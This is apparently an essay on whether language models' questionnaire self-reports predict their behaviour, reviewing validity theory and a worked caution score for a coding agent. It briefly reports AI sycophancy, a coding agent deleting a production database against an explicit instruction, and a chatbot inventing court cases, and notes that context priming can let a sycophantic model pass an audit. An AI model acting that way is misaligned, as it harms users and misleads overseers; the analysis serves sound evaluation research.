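Sycophancy is a clear case of context priming. After answering questions about independent judgment, several models almost never switched to the dissenting opinion. In a fresh conversation, the same models switched 75% to 100% of the time. The questionnaire had acted as a mild instruction. An auditor who asked about sycophancy and then tested for it in the same conversation could therefore pass a model that gives way in most other conversations.

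Honesty is the best candidate for a common cause, because most of the correlation remained. Kocielnik and colleagues call this conclusion provisional because they couldn't run all their usual checks and the two honesty policies aren't true opposites.

They also take the lasting negative correlation for implicit bias as a sign of a common origin in training, but it has a simpler possible explanation. Suppose a model always says it intends to avoid bias and always makes the same stereotyped pairings. When it is scored against two opposed policies, its behaviour matches the one it endorses less, which is enough to produce a negative correlation in any conversation. Training may well have produced both the stated intentions and the stereotypes. But the correlation can arise without either of them varying, so it is not evidence of validity on the causal theory.

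Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behaviour over all four tasks when the two were measured in separate conversations. Giving the models 30 personas to play made self-reports more consistent between conversations in three quarters of the combinations of model and task, but it didn't produce a link to behaviour in any model that had lacked one. The correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

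### Differences between models

Kocielnik and colleagues also report that differences between models' self-reports are associated with differences in their behaviour, so questionnaires could help people choose a model. They tested only eleven models, which is few for such a claim, and Contreras did not find this association in his comparison of 25.

His questions concern habits specific to language models, so if the answers fail to predict behaviour, the reason can't be that human personality words don't apply to models. He grouped the questions into scales for responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity, each with an alpha of at least 0.93. He then collected 2,500 replies to 20 everyday prompts. Language models from three developers rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

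The self-reports correlated with the human ratings at 0.09 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Human and machine ratings of the same models correlated at 0.51, so the raters were not just guessing. Because of noise in the human ratings, the highest correlation Contreras could have observed was between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the scale, far above 0.09.

Self-reports matched people's ratings less well for guardedness, the scale closest to caution, than for most other scales. People agreed with each other most about which models were guarded, but their ratings correlated with the models' self-reports at −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but the raters placed it 1.92 standard deviations above average.

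Verbosity came closest to a successful prediction, with a correlation of 0.40, but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Contreras estimates that he would need about 50 models to confirm a correlation of that size. Self-reported verbosity had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote.

The format of the questions also mattered. The models' ranking on short scenarios with four options was unrelated to their ranking on direct statements about the same tendencies. Someone who had seen only one format could have reported a ranking of models by caution that the other format would not have reproduced.

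The responsiveness scale shows how a prediction can seem to succeed. Self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people, and the two kinds of rating correlated at 0.59. If one trait lay behind all three measures, with positive loadings a for self-report, b for machine ratings and c for human ratings, self-reports and human ratings would correlate at ac. This is at least as large as the product of the other two correlations, ab × bc, because b² is at most 1. That product is 0.31, so the observed 0.18 is lower than a single trait would predict. With 25 models, the shortfall could be chance. If it is real, the self-reports and machine ratings share something that people don't see in the replies, and a developer who checked questionnaires only against machine ratings would miss the discrepancy.

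### Advice and everyday replies

Two groups of researchers tested language models' self-reports by asking the models for advice, as people often do. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into 2,262 situations, each with two possible courses of action, one in line with the statement and one against it. Then 25 models gave advice in their own words, and another model matched each reply to one of the two actions.

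Self-reports predicted the advice poorly. For example, models often agreed that one should think before acting and then recommended the impulsive option. This failure is stronger evidence against self-reports than a weak link between the Big Five and behaviour in a card game, because the statements matched the situations.

Even where people split evenly between the two actions, repeated advice from one model agreed more than 90% of the time, although the researchers had told the models to commit to one action. This consistency favours Mischel's method, because a few replies to a situation show what a model will nearly always recommend in it, without a questionnaire. Replies from ten different models also agreed at least 83% of the time on average, so there were few differences between models for any score to predict.

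*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compares traits within each model instead, such as whether a model scores higher on benevolence or on power. The researchers used 104 real requests, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how closely each reply resembled their own thinking, which made it possible to link replies to values and Big Five traits. The researchers calculated the probability of each reply under eight open models.

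Two questionnaires on the same ten values ranked them similarly in the same model, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. A ranking based on the probabilities the model gave to replies written by others correlated with the questionnaire rankings at only about 0.3. For the Big Five, the correlation was 0.77 between questionnaires, and 0.26 and 0.11 between questionnaires and replies. The probability of a reply depends partly on its style and length, but the gap remained after a correction for length. People's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with, so it was reasonable to compare the two measures.

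Part of the explanation seems to be that models could usually tell which trait a questionnaire item measured, but almost never which trait a reply expressed. So the researchers rewrote the items to be less obvious, for instance replacing "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The traits then explained 24% of the variance in Big Five answers, down from 49%. Agreement between questionnaires and replies rose on average, which suggests that subtler items might predict replies somewhat better.

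### Self-ratings and public failures

Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposites, such as orderly and chaotic, and compared the results with people's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*. GPT-5.0's nearest matches included Data, the android from *Star Trek*. For the 12 models they class as closed-source, the relationships among self-rated traits were similar to those in the fictional characters, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87. The highest correlation among the other ten models was 0.49.

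Prama and colleagues then compared the self-ratings with public reports of failures. In one, from April 2026, the founder of a software company said that a coding agent running on Claude had deleted the company's production database, despite an instruction never to run destructive commands unless the user asked. In another, a lawyer submitted a court brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Prama and colleagues conclude that models describe themselves as having the values their developers intend but do not reliably act on them.

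This is weak evidence about prediction, because Prama and colleagues ran no behavioural tests on the models. A careful model can still delete a database, so one such incident doesn't show that models which rate themselves as careful are no more careful than others. Testing that would require counting such incidents in models with high and low ratings. The invented court cases also date from 2023, before most of the rated models existed. Nearly all the models rated themselves as knowledgeable and competent, and ratings that hardly differ between models can't predict which of them will invent a source.

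### When a score has earned a prediction

Suppose a bank wants to use the caution score to choose between two models for handling transfers. The bank has good grounds for using it if the following hold:

- The score has predicted behaviour across many models, since the bank is comparing models and not runs of one model.
- The researchers gave the questionnaire and the tasks in separate conversations.
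- They chose the tasks before seeing the results, and the tasks don't repeat the wording of the items.
- The score predicts better than a small sample of the models' actual transfers, or nearly as well at a much lower cost.
- The prediction has held for models from developers who weren't in the original comparison.

This is enough for transfers like those the researchers tested, and the bank needs no theory of caution. But if the bank wants to let the model approve loans, for which it has no outcomes yet, it has to rely on the claim that whatever made the model careful with transfers will also make it careful with loans. The evidence for that claim would be that the score predicts several different behaviours, and that each item's correlations with them are proportional to its loading. If Ask alone predicted the transfers, the bank would have learned nothing about how the model would handle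 loans.

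## Building and testing the full case for a trait score

A bank deciding whether a caution score is good enough for loans can combine evidence about how the answers correlate, how they vary between conversations, how they change when researchers intervene on the model, and what the score predicts. On the causal theory of validity, this evidence matters only for showing whether caution exists and produces the answers. Psychologists have two other well-known ways of combining the evidence. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl checked whether scores relate to other things as a theory predicts. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane judged whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of the scores.

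### A construct as a place in a network

The simplest way to validate a test is to correlate it with a criterion, an outcome that everyone accepts as the right standard. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, wrote about attributes such as anxiety that have no such criterion. They imagined a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That is enough to predict sweating, but a researcher who says that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. The test also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class or career aims, which counts against the ambition explanation.

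Such predictions come from the construct's nomological network, the theory that gives the construct its meaning. The laws in this network can connect observations with one another, constructs with observations, or constructs with other constructs, and at least some must involve observations. People learn what anxiety is, for example, by finding more of the laws that involve it.

A test can end up more trustworthy than the standard it was first checked against. People first judged temperature by touch, and the mercury thermometer was credible partly because it agreed with touch. But it gave more consistent results, such as nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material, and people no longer use touch to correct a thermometer. A test of caution in language models might likewise start from people's impressions of the models and later replace those impressions as the standard.

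When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl see three possible explanations: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was a poor test of the prediction. A researcher may change the theory, but must then test the new version with new data. For people who want to use the test, however, they consider negative evidence a reason not to use it until someone has resolved the conflict.

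Cronbach and Meehl also want to know how much of the variation in scores comes from the construct. Suppose a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, which is irrelevant to creativity by definition. Then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant. If the test correlates at 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that requires creativity, then about 36% is relevant, although the test and the puzzle might also share something irrelevant. The creativity share is therefore roughly between 36% and 84%. A range like this is often more useful than the causal theory's classification of a test as either valid or not.

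### What a network leaves open

Borsboom and colleagues object that a network gives a term a meaning without showing that the term refers to anything real. They also think few psychological terms have networks precise enough to pick out one attribute. Suppose a questionnaire correlates with how often language models add warnings and decline requests, but not with how well they do arithmetic. Either caution or a tendency to produce whatever looks safe would explain this pattern.

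Psychologists have also used the method less than its fame suggests. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers use networks to quantify construct validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, reports relative agreement that researchers in education and the social sciences have not found networks of the kind Cronbach and Meehl described.

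Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks are thin because it is hard to give the same people many tests, but it is easy to give one language model hundreds. He adds that if a causal structure exists, it will produce systematic correlations, so a score has to fit the network on either theory. This is a good reason to check the fit, but in giving it he concedes Borsboom's point that a good fit is not enough.

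Cronbach and Meehl's paper contains a better reply, because they accept much more than correlations as evidence, including observations of how people arrive at their answers and experiments that change the respondent. In their example, if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, the test may well measure intellectual ability, but if only the scores improve, that counts against the test. The same comparison could help distinguish caution from a tendency to produce safe-looking answers. If the network includes such experiments, followers of Borsboom and of Cronbach and Meehl would collect much of the same evidence, though they would still disagree about whether the trait has to exist.

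### Judging an interpretation and a use

In 1995 Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, described validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions that people base on scores. He names two main ways in which scores go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out part of the construct, as a caution questionnaire would if it had no item about steps that cannot be undone. In construct-irrelevant variance, something else affects the scores, such as a habit of agreeing. Messick distinguishes six aspects of the evidence, which would lead to these questions about the caution items:

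| Aspect | Question about the caution score |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the important parts of caution? |
| Substantive | Do the answers come from the processes that the theory describes? |
| Structural | Does averaging the answers match how the parts of caution fit together? |
| Generalizability | Does the score mean the same across models, settings and tasks? |
| External | Does it correlate with what it should, and not with what it shouldn't? |
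| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? |

Messick doesn't require every kind of evidence, but if one kind is unavailable, the researcher has to argue that the rest is sufficient. The causal theory, however, always requires evidence about what produces the answers.

His inclusion of consequences is controversial, but he counts a harm against an interpretation only when it comes from a flaw in the measurement. Suppose a developer uses the questionnaire to choose an agent and rejects a careful one because it tends to pick the low end of every scale. That harm comes from construct-irrelevant variance, so it counts against the interpretation. If the developer instead picks an agent that really is careful and customers find it slow, that is a business problem, and the interpretation may still be right.

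Three organisations of educators, psychologists and measurement specialists jointly publish the professional standards in the United States, which take a similar view. According to Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, the standards define validity as how far evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. She welcomes the definition because it treats interpretation and use as a single idea. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that interpretation and use are incompatible concerns and that putting both under one word has held back research on validity.

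Messick's broad list of evidence gives a researcher little guidance on where to start and when to stop. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposed that the necessary evidence depends on how the score is interpreted. The researcher first writes out every step from the answers to the decision and then tests the doubtful ones. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's framework, describes four steps. Scoring turns an observation into a number. Generalisation treats that number as a sign of how the respondent would do across the whole test setting, and extrapolation treats it as a sign of performance in the real world. The last step, implications, uses the score to reach a decision.

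Modest claims need less evidence. Hathcoat gives the example of twenty questions on statistical hypothesis testing. A teacher who uses them as a record of what students learned in a course might only need to check that the questions match the course. Using them to measure aptitude for statistics would take much stronger evidence.

People building a validity argument can also overlook an assumption. Kane worked through the argument for a test that places students in remedial algebra or calculus, and Messick pointed out that Kane had not examined the use of a total score. In a total score, a student's strength in some algebra skills could make up for a lack of others that calculus requires.

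Borsboom objects that Kane's scheme can support any claim about scores with any kind of evidence, so it has little to do with measurement in particular. Hathcoat answers that the causal claim can be one of the interpretations. A researcher can write "differences in caution cause differences in these scores" into the argument and collect evidence for it. This seems right, and a scheme that also handles other claims is useful for making decisions. But Kane's scheme doesn't require anyone to include the causal claim. A developer could defend only the modest claim that a model gives careful-sounding answers, publish the result as a "caution score", and leave readers to assume the causal claim.

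### Four proposals for language models

Freiesleben applies Cronbach and Meehl's approach to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare language models. He asks an evaluator to do four things:

1. Before writing any test, describe the network: which tasks make up the capability, and how it should relate to other capabilities.
2. Build a benchmark for each task, and check that its items are representative and that it agrees with other benchmarks of the same task.
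3. Combine the task scores into a weighted average, calculate it for many models, and check whether the correlations with other capabilities match the network.
4. If they don't match, revise the benchmarks or the network.

Freiesleben's example is reasoning, with a network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. In this network, reasoning should correlate with working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, and be independent of emotional intelligence. A model that is excellent at reasoning but poor at working memory would conflict with the network. In such a case, he would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because researchers have only begun to validate them properly.

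The risk of this preference is that the network describes people, so an evaluator who always revises the benchmarks could end up with a set on which language models look human. Cronbach and Meehl's demand for new data after every revision would help, especially if the data came from models released later. Also, Freiesleben's capability score is a composite, so it can't cause the task scores. He accepts this, since he chose networks partly to avoid claiming that capabilities exist inside the model.

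Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to estimate capabilities from many models' results on a public leaderboard. An ordinary factor model fitted to such results has one dominant factor, which Kearns finds is mostly a proxy for the language model's size. Principal components have the same problem. Kearns therefore adds size as a separate variable that affects the capabilities, which in turn affect the benchmark results, with some measurement error. This version fitted better than the factor model on measures that account for complexity, and it predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the principal components method.

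An evaluator who follows Kearns has to record what else differs between models before naming a factor. Suppose Warn and Decline correlate at 0.56 across models, and each correlates at 0.70 with size. Holding size constant lowers their correlation to (0.56 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.14. Caution could still exist and increase with size, but an evaluator would then learn little from the two answers beyond the model's size. Developers often don't publish model sizes, which limits this check.

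Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for the *Annual Review of Psychology*, combines the study of what scores mean with the study of what experiments can show about causes. Lin asks evaluators to provide stronger evidence for more ambitious claims. A researcher who uses a language model to sort essays by how cautious they sound needs to show that the sorting is accurate and doesn't depend on the prompt's wording. To say that the model itself is cautious, the researcher also needs to show what the questionnaire measures in models and to control the test conditions. Claiming that the model simulates cautious people requires a match with human data, and claiming that it explains human caution requires evidence that its internal processes are informative about people's.

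Lin puts reliability first. If a measure has a reliability of 0.40, its correlation with even a perfectly measured outcome can't exceed √0.40, or about 0.63. Small changes to a prompt can make a measurement unreliable. Lin cites Oh and Demberg, who found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the GPT models' apparent moral preferences.

Lin also includes Borsboom's two conditions, and lists as a threat that a model's answers come from next-token prediction instead of the psychological process that the score presupposes. This threat alone can't settle whether the score is valid, because a language model produces every answer by next-token prediction, whether or not a lasting state of caution made the token probable. An evaluator has to look at what in the activations raised the token's probability.

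Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) propose a validity-centred framework in *Measurement to Meaning*. According to Freiesleben, it follows Messick and Kane in requiring evaluators to justify the conclusions they draw from a benchmark score, but adds nomological networks for complex constructs. The combination seems sensible, since Kane's steps organise the evidence and a network defines constructs such as "reasoning" or "caution".

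### A caution score for a coding agent

Suppose a developer sells a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. The software currently makes the user confirm every deletion. The agent averages 4.5 out of 5 on Warn, Decline, Unsure and Ask, and the developer claims this shows that it will ask before deleting files, so the confirmation step can go. Kane's four steps divide the claim into parts that can each fail:

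| Step | What has to be true | Study | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 4.5 reflects the content of the agent's answers | Reverse the response options and add reverse-keyed items | The score depends on the layout or on a habit of agreeing |
| Generalisation | Other caution items in other conversations would give a similar score | Give many items under many system prompts, with repetitions | The score depends on which items or prompts the developer chose |
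| Extrapolation | Agents with higher scores ask more often before deleting | Run questionnaires and file tasks in separate conversations, for many models | Scores don't predict asking, or do so only within one conversation |
| Decision | Removing the confirmation is better than the alternatives | Count deletions without asking, and compare the cost of lost files with that of safeguards | A cheap safeguard would prevent more harm than it costs |

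**Scoring.** The developer adds four reverse-keyed items, such as "I delete files without checking with the user", and the agent averages 4.4 on them as well. With Meyer and colleagues' correction for the habit of agreeing, its caution score is 3 + (4.5 − 4.4) / 2, or 3.05, near the middle of the scale. The claim would fail at this step, before the developer had run any file tasks.

**Generalisation.** Suppose instead that the agent passes, and the developer repeats the items under ten system prompts from real customers. The average score is about 4.0, but the agent averages 4.8 under seven prompts and 2.2 under the three that tell it to work without interrupting anyone. Customers who write such prompts probably also leave their agents unsupervised. The developer could still defend a narrower claim about the other seven prompts.

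**Extrapolation** is the step most likely to fail, because self-reports have predicted behaviour in separate conversations poorly. The developer could build copies of typical software projects in which deleting something is a natural part of the task, and record whether each of several dozen models asks first. Changing one detail of a task can unintentionally change what a model assumes about the rest of the situation. Lin describes a study in which a model was told that a product cost $8 instead of $5 and apparently assumed that competitors' prices had changed as well. Similarly, renaming a folder from "temp" to "clients" could lead a model to assume that other people depend on the files.

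If the agent scores high and then deletes a folder without asking, any of Cronbach and Meehl's three explanations could apply. The questionnaire may not measure caution. The theory that cautious agents ask first may be wrong, because a cautious agent might make a backup and carry on. Or the task may be flawed, for example because the agent had no way to ask the user a question. The developer should keep the confirmation step until it knows which explanation is right.

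The developer could also skip the questionnaire and watch the agent directly. If the agent asks first in all 300 independent test tasks, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails to ask in fewer than about 1% of similar tasks. To be worth using, a questionnaire would have to add to that, for example by helping predict the agent's behavior in kinds of work that the 300 tasks left out.

**Decision.** Even a good prediction may not justify removing the safeguard. Suppose the agent fails to ask before 0.5% of deletions, and 2% of those failures destroy something that has no backup. That is one loss in 10,000 deletions. If a loss costs $5,000 on average, the expected cost is 50 cents per deletion. A confirmation that takes ten seconds of an employee's time, at $36 an hour, costs 10 cents, so the developer should keep the confirmation or make automatic backups.

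### Where the causal theory asks for more

All four steps could succeed even if the agent had no general caution, for instance if developers had trained the tested models to answer carefully and, separately, to act carefully. The claim about deletions would then be correct, but under the causal theory the questionnaire would not be a valid test of caution.

A developer who wants to call the score a measurement of caution therefore also needs to show that a state of the model produces the answers. Steering or training experiments would provide evidence if they shifted the four answers in proportion to their loadings. To support the deletion claim as well, the same intervention would have to make the agent ask more often before it deletes files.

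As with the bank's loans, evidence of a common cause matters most when the job changes. Suppose the next version of the agent can also delete database tables. With this evidence, the developer can test a prediction that raising the state should also make the agent ask before deleting tables. Without it, the developer must start the extrapolation step again.

In another respect, the causal theory requires less than Kane does. Hathcoat notes that, on Borsboom's view, a university entrance test's usefulness for admissions is separate from its validity. Similarly, caution could exist in the agent and produce all four answers, yet the agent could still delete old folders without asking because it mistook them for temporary files. The questionnaire would then be a valid test of caution, but the developer would be wrong to remove the confirmation step.
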